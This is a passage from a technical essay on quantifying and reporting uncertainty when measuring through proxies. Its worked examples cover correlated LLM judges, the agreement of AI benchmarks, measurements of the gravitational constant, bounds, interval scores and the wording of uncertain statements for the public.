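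The worry about manipulation is more serious, but an analyst can reduce it by fixing the distributions before seeing the corrected result. The analyst can also show the results for several alternatives and the value at which the conclusion would change, as with the prior for the unscored cases. For example, the claim that the system answers more than 55% of tasks correctly holds as long as the grader's specificity is above 0.77. A reader who distrusts the analyst's distribution can then judge whether the specificity is that high.

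### Reporting a bias that stays uncorrected

Sometimes an analyst knows of a bias but reports the uncorrected figure, perhaps because a regulation prescribes the method or a published series has to stay comparable. The GUM discourages this except in very special circumstances, and it advises against enlarging the stated uncertainty instead of applying a known correction.

Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry also recommend correcting the result wherever possible in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (1997). When correction isn't possible, they propose an asymmetric interval that extends further on the side where the true value probably lies. The table compares the options for a reading of 60 that is known to be 3 units too high. The standard uncertainty, including the uncertainty of the bias, is 1, and the margins are twice that for roughly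 95% coverage.

| Way of reporting | Statement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the bias | 57 ± 2 | 55 to 59 |
| Leave the reading and use an asymmetric interval | 60, +0/−5 | 55 to 60 |
| Add the bias to the margin on both sides | 60 ± 5 | 55 to 65 |
| Combine 1 and 3 as the root of the sum of squares, then double | 60 ± 6.3 | 53.7 to 66.3 |

All four ranges contain the values from 55 to 59. The two symmetric ranges around 60 also include higher values, up to 65 or 66, which the analyst has good reason to rule out. The asymmetric interval excludes most of these values, but it still extends to 60 because its upper limit can't fall below the reported value.

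An analyst who knows the direction of a bias but not its exact size can still correct for it. If the reading of 60 is too high by somewhere between 0 and 6 units, with every value equally likely, the best correction is to subtract 3, and the standard uncertainty of that correction is 3/√3, or about 1.7. Combining this with the reading's own standard uncertainty of 1 gives a standard uncertainty of 2. The corrected estimate is 57 ± 4, where the interval extends two standard uncertainties either side.

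## Combining several proxies and testing the interval

People trust a value more when several proxies point to it than when only one does. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the proxies could all be wrong for the same reason.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose k proxies estimate the same target θ, and proxy i gives

Xᵢ = θ + T + Eᵢ

Here T is an error that all the proxies share, with standard deviation τ, and Eᵢ is the proxy's own independent error, with standard deviation σ. The average contains T in full, while the separate errors partly cancel, so

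variance of the average = τ² + σ²/k

If σ is 10, τ is 8 and there are four proxies, the variance is 64 + 25 = 89 and the standard error is 9.4. An analyst who overlooks the shared error would report 5.

| Number of proxies | Standard error if the analyst ignores shared error | Actual standard error | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 87% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 70% |
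| 16 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 44% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.0 | 0% |

Subtracting one proxy from another cancels T (X₁ − X₂ = E₁ − E₂), so close agreement between proxies is evidence that σ is small but does not constrain τ.

The shared error makes the proxies' errors correlated, with correlation ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), or 0.39 in this example. Averaging k such proxies is as good as averaging k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four are therefore equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/ρ, or 2.6.

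Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, happened to find the same average correlation among language models used as graders. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In Kohli's simulations, differences in item difficulty, which would make any group of judges fail together, explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset.

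### Looking for shared error

Proxies that use the same data can share an error, so an analyst should trace each one back to its original measurements and calibration set, and treat near-copies as one proxy. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) shows how much near-copies can change an estimate. The probability of warming by more than 2 °C under a medium-emissions scenario was 0.72 with 13 selected climate models and 0.85 with all 24 available models. The added models included variants of the two with the strongest assumed effect of carbon dioxide.

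Proxies with separate data can still rest on the same assumption. An analyst can check for this by changing an assumption and seeing which estimates move together. If two laboratories both assume that ancient seawater had the same chemistry as modern seawater when they convert shell chemistry into temperature, their agreement doesn't support that assumption. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2009) argues that the spread of climate models probably understates the real uncertainty because the groups that built them had exchanged methods and results for years.

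Biases from shared incentives are harder to trace. If a company's press releases, investor briefings and interviews all give the same number of users, they amount to one source, because the same people benefit from a high figure. Researchers may also stop looking for errors once their result matches the accepted one, as may have happened with measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s.

Where the true values of some cases are known, an analyst can measure the correlation between the proxies' errors instead of guessing it from their origins, since such guesses can be badly wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models that chose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from rival companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent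 judges. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading commercial model was paired with a smaller open one. Adding five of the open models to six commercial ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), because the open models made more mistakes.

Ignoring the correlation can also change a conclusion. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between two sets of answers, while a test that counted each pair of answers once did not.

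### When proxies disagree by more than their intervals allow

Suppose four proxies give 100, 101, 102 and 121, each with a standard uncertainty of 3. Their average is 106, with a standard error of 1.5 if the errors are independent. But the fourth value is about six standard uncertainties from the other three, so at least one of the stated uncertainties must be too small.

The usual measure of such disagreement is the Birge ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge:

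R = √[Σ((xᵢ − x̄)/uᵢ)²/(n − 1)]

where uᵢ is the stated uncertainty of estimate xᵢ, n is the number of estimates and x̄ is their average, weighted by 1/uᵢ². If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors independent, R should be close to 1. With four estimates, it exceeds 1.6 by chance only 5% of the time. In this example it is 3.3. Birge's remedy is to multiply every uncertainty by R, which raises each from 3 to 10 and the standard error of the average from 1.5 to 5.0.

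*Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) interprets a ratio below 1 as a sign that the stated uncertainties are too large, but shared error can also produce a low ratio. If the proxies with σ = 10 and τ = 8 correctly state a total uncertainty of 12.8, R will typically be about 0.8, because the shared error doesn't add to the differences between them. A low ratio is therefore no reason to narrow the interval.

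A random-effects model adds to each uncertainty instead of multiplying it. It assumes that every estimate has an additional error with a common standard deviation, which the analyst estimates from the excess scatter. In the example, that standard deviation is 9.6, which raises the uncertainty from 3 to √(3² + 9.6²), again about 10. When the stated uncertainties differ, Birge's method keeps the relative weights unchanged, while the random-effects model makes them more equal, so that an estimate with a very small stated uncertainty no longer dominates the average.

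The random-effects model is usually the safer choice for proxies. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) points out that a common multiplier works poorly when laboratories have very different systematic errors. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports that random effects still work reasonably well when the multiplier model is true, but that using the multiplier model when the random-effects model is true can make the result unreliable. According to *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025), Birge's method can also bias the average when the excess scatter is large.

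Neither method identifies the faulty estimate. If the fourth proxy is wrong, the other three give 101 with a standard error of 1.7. If those three share an error and only the fourth is sound, the answer is near 121. An interval of two standard errors either side of the average runs from 96 to 116, which is much too wide in the first case and excludes the answer in the second. An analyst who cannot tell which case applies should report the estimates from both groups. Manski similarly argues that policymakers should allow for each credible climate model being correct instead of relying on a single merged projection.

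### Sixteen measurements of gravity

For decades, measurements of Newton's gravitational constant, G, have disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the committee that recommends the constants' values multiplied the uncertainties of all 16 available measurements by 3.9 to bring them into acceptable agreement. Much of the conflict came from three experiments, whose results differed from the adjusted value by 7.7, 6.8 and 4.8 times their stated uncertainties.

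Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, object that widening every interval penalises good measurements along with bad ones. A Zurich measurement only 0.3 uncertainties from the average received the same multiplier as the worst outlier. They propose a model that lets the additional error differ between groups of measurements. This is fairer if the measurements near the consensus are the accurate ones. But if most measurements share an error, the model will assign the largest additional error to the few without it.

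A more direct approach is to repeat the suspect measurement. Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST*, using the French apparatus that had produced the largest discrepancy, after it was moved to the US standards institute (NIST). NIST announced a value 0.02% to 0.03% below the French one, a difference roughly ten times the uncertainty originally stated.

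*Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (2026) compares the new result with all the earlier measurements except the French one. Under the stated uncertainties, the probability of a discrepancy at least this large is about 1 in 80 million. Tripling all the uncertainties raises the probability to 38%, so the conflict seems to disappear although nobody has explained it. The paper also finds a possible clue to the cause in the difference between the apparatus's two modes of operation, which looks more like a constant offset in the twisting force than an error proportional to that force. An analyst who only widened the intervals would have no reason to look for this offset.

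### The highest of several lower bounds

Combining lower bounds means choosing the highest estimate instead of averaging them, and that estimate tends to be too high because its sampling error is likely to be positive. Suppose four true lower bounds all equal 50, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 5. The highest estimate will average about 55. With ten such bounds, it will average about 58.

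In *Intersection Bounds*, Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009) correct each bound before choosing among them. For lower bounds, the analyst subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimated bound, then takes the highest result. With k independent, normally distributed estimates, a simple version uses the multiplier c that solves Φ(c)ᵏ = 0.95, which is 2.12 for three bounds. The resulting limit is above the highest true bound at most 5% of the time.

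| Estimated lower bound | Standard error | After subtracting 2.12 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1 | 49.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 45.8 |
| 60 | 8 | 43.0 |

Without the correction, the choice would be 60, the least precise of the three bounds. The corrected 95% limit is 49.9. To get a best estimate of the bound instead, Chernozhukov and colleagues use a smaller multiplier, chosen so that the estimate is at or below the true bound at least half the time. In this example, the multiplier is 0.82 and the estimate is 53.4. Their full method uses simulation to allow for correlation between the bounds and excludes those that are clearly too low to matter.

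US wage data illustrate the problem. Each level of an aptitude score gave an upper bound on the share of college graduates with average scores who would earn more than about $24 an hour. The lowest estimated bound came from the high end of the scores, where the estimates were least precise. After the correction, the lowest bound came from a quite different score.

The correction deals only with sampling error. If the assumption behind one bound is false, that bound may be far too high, and an analyst who chooses the highest bound is likely to choose that one.

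### Do tests of the same ability agree?

AI benchmarks are standard sets of test questions used as proxies for abilities that nobody can measure directly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues examined whether benchmarks said to measure the same ability agree more with each other than with other benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure. After excluding eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

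The benchmarks mostly did not distinguish between capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Rankings on two reasoning benchmarks were often no more alike than rankings on a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, and one ability score per model predicted answers to both kinds of question about as well as two separate scores did. Safety benchmarks, however, often agreed only weakly with others in the same group, whether the group covered bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content. Some of these correlations were near or below zero.

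Shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than shared concept did. In a regression that distinguished three scoring formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. Benchmarks graded by a language model mostly clustered together, regardless of what they were meant to measure. The term T would produce this pattern, so ten multiple-choice tests of reasoning may provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

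The approach can also show when benchmarks measure different things. As expected, models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of excessive refusal. But Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise scores on every capability benchmark and make distinct abilities look alike. They also caution that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because safety has several dimensions, rather than because the tests are bad.

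Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for one likely common cause, the number of parameters in each model. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. Size therefore explains only some of the agreement. The rest could reflect a common ability, differences in training, or the format, since all 19 tasks were multiple choice. Kearns's data cannot separate these explanations, but Desai and colleagues' results make format hard to dismiss.

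### Testing an interval on known cases

An analyst can test an interval on cases whose true values are known. In the standard test, the analyst leaves out one case, fits the method to the others, predicts the missing case and checks whether the interval contains its true value. Repeating this for every case gives an estimate of coverage.

If the cases come in families, testing the interval by leaving out one case at a time overstates its coverage for cases from new families. Suppose a proxy's error has a family component with a standard deviation of 3 and an individual component with a standard deviation of 1. Each family has five members, and the method corrects each case by the average error of its relatives. Leaving out one case keeps its four relatives, so the typical error is √(1 + 1/4), or 1.1, and an interval of ± 2.2 has 95% coverage. A case from a new family has no relatives in the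 data, so its typical error is √(9 + 1), or 3.2, and the same interval covers only about half of such cases.

The analyst should therefore leave out one whole family at a time if the target belongs to a new family. Desai and colleagues likewise calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models.

A target may also lie beyond the range of the known cases, as with an AI model more capable than any in the calibration set. The analyst can imitate this by fitting the method to the lower part of the range and testing it on the upper part. Kearns compared three ways of predicting scores on a task, fitting each to the lowest 80% of scores and testing it on the highest 20%. The average squared error rose for all three, from 0.86 to 1.16 for Kearns's method and from 1.70 to 3.56 for a prediction based on size alone. Kearns's method did better than the next best method, but the difference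 was not statistically significant.

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. For Kearns's method, the error rose on only 6 of the 19 tasks, but on one of these, a logic puzzle about who is lying, it rose tenfold. An interval based on the average would be too wide for most tasks and far too narrow for a few. Kearns measured prediction errors, not coverage, but the same split of the data would work for testing intervals.

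Coverage tests need many cases. With 20 independent cases, intervals whose true coverage is only 80% will still contain at least 18 of the 20 true values about 21% of the time.

### Rerunning every defensible analysis

Analysts make many choices that a competent colleague might have made differently. To find out how much these choices matter, they can list the defensible alternatives before seeing any results, run every combination and report the spread. Merkatas and colleagues did something close to this with the 16 measurements of G.

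| Method | Estimate of G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Common multiplier, chosen by maximum likelihood | 6.67429 | 0.00013 |
| Common multiplier that brings every measurement within two uncertainties | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Random effects, normal distribution | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Random effects, heavier tails | 6.67408 | 0.00030 |
| Additional error that differs between groups | 6.67408 | 0.00024 |

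The estimates differ by up to 0.00030, more than twice the smallest standard uncertainty. The choice of method contributes more uncertainty than is given in the first row, and a reader who saw only that row would not know this. The 95% interval from the fourth row contains all the others, so it would be a sensible interval to report.

The spread of the estimates is not a confidence interval. All the analyses use the same data, so the spread leaves out sampling error and any bias in the data. It also depends on which analyses the analyst includes. Adding a poor method can widen it, and adding many variants of one analysis can make that analysis's answer look typical. The report should therefore list the analyses and identify the choice that changes the result most. In the worked cases on AI, those choices include the scoring rule for estimates of model size and the shape of the success curve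 for estimates of task length.

### The interval score

Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. An analyst could give an absurdly wide range for 19 cases and an absurdly narrow one for the twentieth, and achieve 95% coverage with useless intervals. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced in 2007, prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives it in a form equivalent to

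score = width + (2/α) × distance from the true value to the nearest end, if the interval misses

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval, so each unit of a miss costs 40. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true value is 50.

| Interval | Width | Distance missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 51 to 55 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The factor 2/α means that stating one's real uncertainty gives the best expected score. Raising the upper end of a 95% interval by one unit adds 1 to the penalty for width and removes 40 from the penalty for a miss whenever the true value lies beyond the new end. This improves the expected score only while the chance of such a miss exceeds 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds for the lower end, so the best interval leaves 2.5% on each side. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) recommends the score over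 simple coverage because it rewards intervals that are both narrow and reliable.

For the poll of 10,000 people with a 3-point bias, the usual margin of 1.0 points is too narrow. Widening it to 3.8 points restores 95% coverage and improves the average score from about 83 to 8.

Analysts should average the score over many cases and compare methods only on the same cases. If the targets range over several orders of magnitude, scoring their logarithms is better, because otherwise the largest cases will dominate the average.

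### A bias common to every known case

Testing a method against reference values cannot reveal a bias that those values share. Suppose researchers calibrate a shell method at many sites, but every thermometer they use reads 1 °C too high. The method's temperatures will also be 1 °C too high, so they will match the recorded ones. The method will pass tests that leave out a shell, a site or the warmest part of the range, and its interval score will look excellent. Every defensible analysis will contain the same error.

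A similar problem arises when the recorded values are right but all the known cases differ from the target in some respect. Every shell in a modern calibration grew in a modern ocean, so leaving out one ocean at a time does not show how the method performs on an ancient one. Jewson and Hawkins made the same point about climate models in 2009. Modellers had tuned the models to reproduce the past climate, so a good fit to it was weak evidence about the future, and nobody had tested the models on data held back from the tuning.

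The researchers could look for a different kind of evidence, such as a thermometer from another manufacturer. If there is none, they have to use their judgement to account for the bias, as in probabilistic bias analysis. Suppose their tests support a 95% margin of 2 °C, and they think a shared error is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 °C and +2 °C. Including that error widens the margin to about 3 °C, and the extra degree depends entirely on their judgement.

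## Writing the statement

An analyst who has corrected for bias and tested the interval can still mislead readers by stating the result more precisely than the evidence supports. "The city had 6,000 burglaries last year" sounds like a count. If the evidence shows only that burglaries numbered in the thousands, the analyst should write that instead.

### A ladder of forms

*Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* (Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, 2005) turns this rule into a sequence of steps. The analyst starts with the most precise form, a full probability distribution. If the evidence doesn't support it, the analyst moves to the next most precise form, recording the reasons for each choice. The table adapts these steps to an invented city where the police recorded 4,000 burglaries last year.

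| Form | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | "The median estimate is 6,000 burglaries, with a 5% chance of fewer than 4,700, a 25% chance of fewer than 5,400, a 25% chance of more than 6,600 and a 5% chance of more than 7,700." |
| Range with a stated probability | "There is a 90% chance that between 4,700 and 7,700 burglaries took place." |
| Bound | "At least 4,000 burglaries took place, if every recorded case was genuine." |
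| Order of magnitude | "Burglaries numbered in the thousands, not the hundreds or tens of thousands." |
| Direction only | "There were more burglaries than the year before, but the size of the increase is unknown." |
| Direction unclear | "Burglaries may have risen or fallen, because unemployment rose but more homes had alarms." |
| Ignorance | "There is no good evidence on how the number of burglaries changed." |

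To use the top form, the analyst must defend the 5th and 95th percentiles and explain why other distribution shapes are less suitable. A range requires only the two percentiles. Kandlikar and colleagues call these percentiles "bounds", but expect the true value to fall outside them about 10% of the time. An order of magnitude is defensible if no reasonable change in the assumptions would move the value into another category. To state a direction, the analyst needs clearly stronger arguments on one side. The last form applies when every argument about the change is too weak to be plausible, even if researchers know a lot about the quantity itself.

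The third row, a strict bound, is not in the original ladder, and its place in the order is debatable. "At least 4,000" could mean 5,000 burglaries or 50,000, so it doesn't establish the order of magnitude. An analyst with a one-sided bound should check whether the evidence also supports a rougher statement about the other side.

Kandlikar and colleagues applied their steps to a chart from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The chart gave a range for how much each of several factors warms or cools the climate, but the IPCC stated elsewhere that the ranges had no statistical basis. Kandlikar and colleagues judged that the chart could have given a full probability distribution for the effect of greenhouse gases. For sulphate particles, they thought a distribution would have implied knowledge that scientists didn't have, but that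 scientists could at least defend saying the particles had a cooling effect. The range for mineral dust included both warming and cooling, so they suggested that the direction of its effect was unclear.

The IPCC later adopted a similar ladder. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) list six criteria, citing Kandlikar and colleagues. The first covers variables that are ambiguous or poorly understood, and the last covers those with a full probability distribution. They tell report authors to use the most informative form the evidence allows, state their assumptions and estimate how much the result could change if their model of the process is wrong. They warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from the model.

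The guidance also defines words for probabilities. "Likely" means a probability of 66–100%, and "very likely" means 90–100%. An outcome with a 70% chance and one with a 99% chance are therefore both "likely", so Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give the numbers when they can. They also forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because the phrase means a probability of 33–66%.

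Kandlikar and colleagues argue against reporting confidence on a second scale alongside probability, because a very high probability with low confidence is contradictory, as when a forecaster gives a 99% chance of rain but has very little confidence in the forecast. Mastrandrea and colleagues keep both scales but advise authors to give a probability for an event, or a full distribution, only when their confidence is "high" or "very high", which removes most of the contradiction.

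A more basic objection is that the lower forms let analysts avoid committing themselves. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to block quantification, which makes it harder to carry the uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. This is a good reason not to move down the ladder too quickly. But analysts can still calculate with most of the lower forms by treating them as bounds. "In the thousands" means between 1,000 and 10,000, and "more than the year before" means a change greater than zero. Only the last two forms leave nothing to calculate with, and inventing a number for them would carry false precision into every later step.

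### What a complete statement contains

The next table lists what to include in a statement, with an example for the automatic grader whose specificity nobody had measured. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is a complete statement.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | "The share of tasks of this kind that the system answers correctly |
| Value or bound | is probably between 50% and 62%, with a best estimate of 57%. |
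| Proxy | The estimate comes from an automatic grader, which passed 60% of 10,000 answers. |
| Sampling interval | Sampling error is about 1 point either way. |
| Direction and likely size of any other bias | The grader's mistakes matter more. Its pass rate is probably too high, by up to 10 points, but could be 2 or 3 points too low. |
| Assumption that matters most | The range depends on our judgement that the grader rejects between 70% and 90% of wrong answers." |

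The number of digits should also fit the uncertainty. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, part of a toolkit for UK government analysts, suggests writing 40% instead of 38.7% if the overall uncertainty is greater than one percentage point. Analysts should round only at the end of the calculation, and should round upper limits up and lower limits down. For example, an upper limit of 9.5% becomes 10%, because 9% would exclude values that the evidence allows.

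The statement names only one assumption because readers lose track of long lists. The toolkit recommends putting the two or three most important caveats first and explaining what each means for the decision. The rest can go in an appendix.

According to the toolkit, analysts shouldn't present a range as final if they know it leaves out substantial uncertainties, and if they have quantified very little, it may be better to give no numbers at all. Giving no numbers is too cautious if the analyst can make a rough allowance for the missing error. An analyst who can't defend even a rough allowance can still give an order of magnitude or a direction.

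### Three sentences rewritten

The three sentences below are invented, but each contains a common mistake.

Suppose a laboratory's test cannot measure arsenic concentrations below 5 micrograms per litre, and it detects no arsenic in a sample of well water. A writer who reports that "the well water contains 5 micrograms of arsenic per litre" has presented an upper bound as an estimate. A better version is "The well water contains less than 5 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the lowest concentration the test can measure. The actual concentration could be much lower."

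Suppose researchers survey 10,000 people online and write, "Among all adults, 54% (± 1 point) support the proposal." The margin covers only sampling error. If earlier surveys by the same method missed known results by about 3 points on average, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, combining that error with the sampling standard error of 0.5 points gives √(0.5² + 3²), or about 3 points, and the 95% margin is 6 points. A better version is "In an online survey of 10,000 people, 54% supported the proposal. Allowing for the errors of past surveys of this kind, support among all adults is probably between 48% and 60%." The original version implies that a majority of adults support the proposal, which the evidence doesn't establish.

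When researchers have found only a range, it is better to report the range than its midpoint, because the midpoint depends on the scale. If they find only that a lake holds between 1,000 and 10,000 fish, the midpoint is 5,500 on a linear scale but about 3,200 on a logarithmic scale, which treats equal ratios as equal distances. A better statement than "The lake holds about 5,500 fish" is "The lake holds between 1,000 and 10,000 fish, and the survey gives no reason to prefer any number in that range."

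The toolkit warns that readers may treat all values in a range given without a best estimate as equally likely, but assume that values near a best estimate are more likely than those near the ends. The analyst should therefore include a best estimate only if the evidence favours the middle of the range.

### How readers respond

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and one on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

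In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Only the group that read the verbal statement trusted the number significantly less than the group that saw the number alone.

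Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments. The table gives the differences from the group that saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations. A difference of about 0.2 is usually considered small, and about 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Number with a range | Number with a verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
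| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The fourth experiment used UK migration figures, because public opinion on migration is divided. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but their attitudes did not change how they responded to the uncertainty. In the BBC experiment, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but it had no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

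*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70–80 needed hospital care. Adding a range from 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.11 standard deviations, and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.19. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. The drop from the verbal statement was about a third as large as in the earlier experiments, but again larger than the drop from the range. Three of the four original authors took part, so this was not an independent replication. Kerr and colleagues also cite another group's study, in which people shown a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people shown a single number. *How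 to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (KFi, 2026) describes further evidence for journalists, from Charlotte Dries and colleagues' meta-analysis of 28 experiments.

Readers who see a range may still not take the uncertainty into account. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, which made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK figures for current or forecast deaths. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081, but people who saw the range did not consider the number any more uncertain than those who didn't. Ranges may preserve trust partly because many readers overlook them. A writer who needs readers to notice how wide a range is should explain what the width means, for example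 that the hospital might need twice as many beds.

The verbal statements that participants read in the experiments were vague about both the direction and the size of the error, so the results don't show that explaining a bias in words reduces trust. "Probably too high, by up to 10 points" is much more specific, and its effect on trust could be closer to that of a range.

### Current practice

Official statisticians have detailed guidance on all this, but they don't always follow it. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which regulates UK official statistics, reviewed its past work in *Approaches to communicating uncertainty in the statistical system* (2022). It found that statisticians usually described uncertainty better in bulletins than in data tables, dashboards and downloadable datasets, so people who use only the data may never see the warning. Statisticians often reported biases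 unclearly, for instance by omitting the number of people who didn't respond to a survey. Some published confidence intervals without explaining them.

The regulator also criticised vague caveats such as "figures should be treated with caution". These can become so common that people ignore them, or they can put people off statistics that are good enough for their purpose. The regulator suggested adding words such as "around" or "about" to signal uncertainty, but this probably won't help much. In two of van der Bles and colleagues' online experiments, participants saw numbers with "estimated" or "around" in front of them as no more uncertain than numbers on their own.

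Scientific papers often omit the uncertainty in their explanatory variables, which is where a proxy often enters the analysis. In *Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines*, Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues checked whether 480 papers from seven fields, published at the end of 2019, quantified the uncertainty in their outcomes, explanatory variables, parameters and model structure. The papers did this least often for explanatory variables. Even in oceanography and climate science, the two best fields, under a quarter reported any uncertainty in them. Simmonds and colleagues accept that quantifying every source is sometimes impossible, and recommend that authors then explain why they omitted a source and how the omission could affect their conclusions.

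Reporting is also poor in AI evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The proportion that gave an interval for each score could be lower, because papers that only ran a test also counted. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately across all the questions (0.52 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some papers may be misclassified.

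An ordinary confidence interval would not be enough for the other 84%, because it treats the test questions as a random sample of the tasks that the benchmark represents. Only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for any of their questions, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever questions were readily available. For these benchmarks, the statement about bias that the interval does not cover matters most, and it usually has to be a judgement.

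Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, uses a simple form of the ladder. Its database of AI models includes estimates of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, which developers often keep secret. Epoch AI labels these records "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning the estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 respectively. A speculative estimate could therefore be about 30 times too high or too low, a range spanning a factor of about 900. A chart that plots all the estimates as identical dots omits this information.

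### Acting on a range or a bound

Manski calls it "incredible certitude" when researchers or officials report exact findings that rest on poorly supported assumptions. He objects that strong assumptions reduce credibility, and that officials who believe an exact forecast have no reason to prepare for it to be wrong or to pay for better data. He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which research groups with different assumptions publish contradictory exact answers. The public then sees a dispute between experts who are each certain, although the evidence supports a single wide range.

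As in the example of the unscored cases, a wide range is a problem for a decision only if it contains the value at which the best decision changes. The toolkit for government analysts acknowledges, however, that decision makers may consider an analysis useless if its uncertainty is large.

Suppose that repairing a bridge costs £1 million and would prevent a collapse costing £100 million. On average, the repair is worthwhile if the probability of a collapse exceeds 1%. If engineers put that probability between 2% and 20%, the range is wide, but the repair is worthwhile at every value in it. The lower bound of 2% would be enough by itself to justify the repair. An upper bound alone would be enough to decide only if it were below 1%, in which case the repair would not be worthwhile. An upper bound of 5% is not enough, because the true probability could be on either side of 1%.

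The harder case is a range that includes 1%, such as 0.5% to 20%. If the city repairs the bridge and the probability was really 0.5%, it has spent £1 million to avoid an expected loss of £0.5 million, so the mistake costs £0.5 million. If the city does nothing and the probability was 20%, it has accepted an expected loss of £20 million to save £1 million, so the mistake costs £19 million. Minimax regret therefore favours the repair. If the analyst had reported only a best estimate of 0.8%, the city would have done nothing, without knowing that wrongly doing nothing could cost far more than an unnecessary repair.

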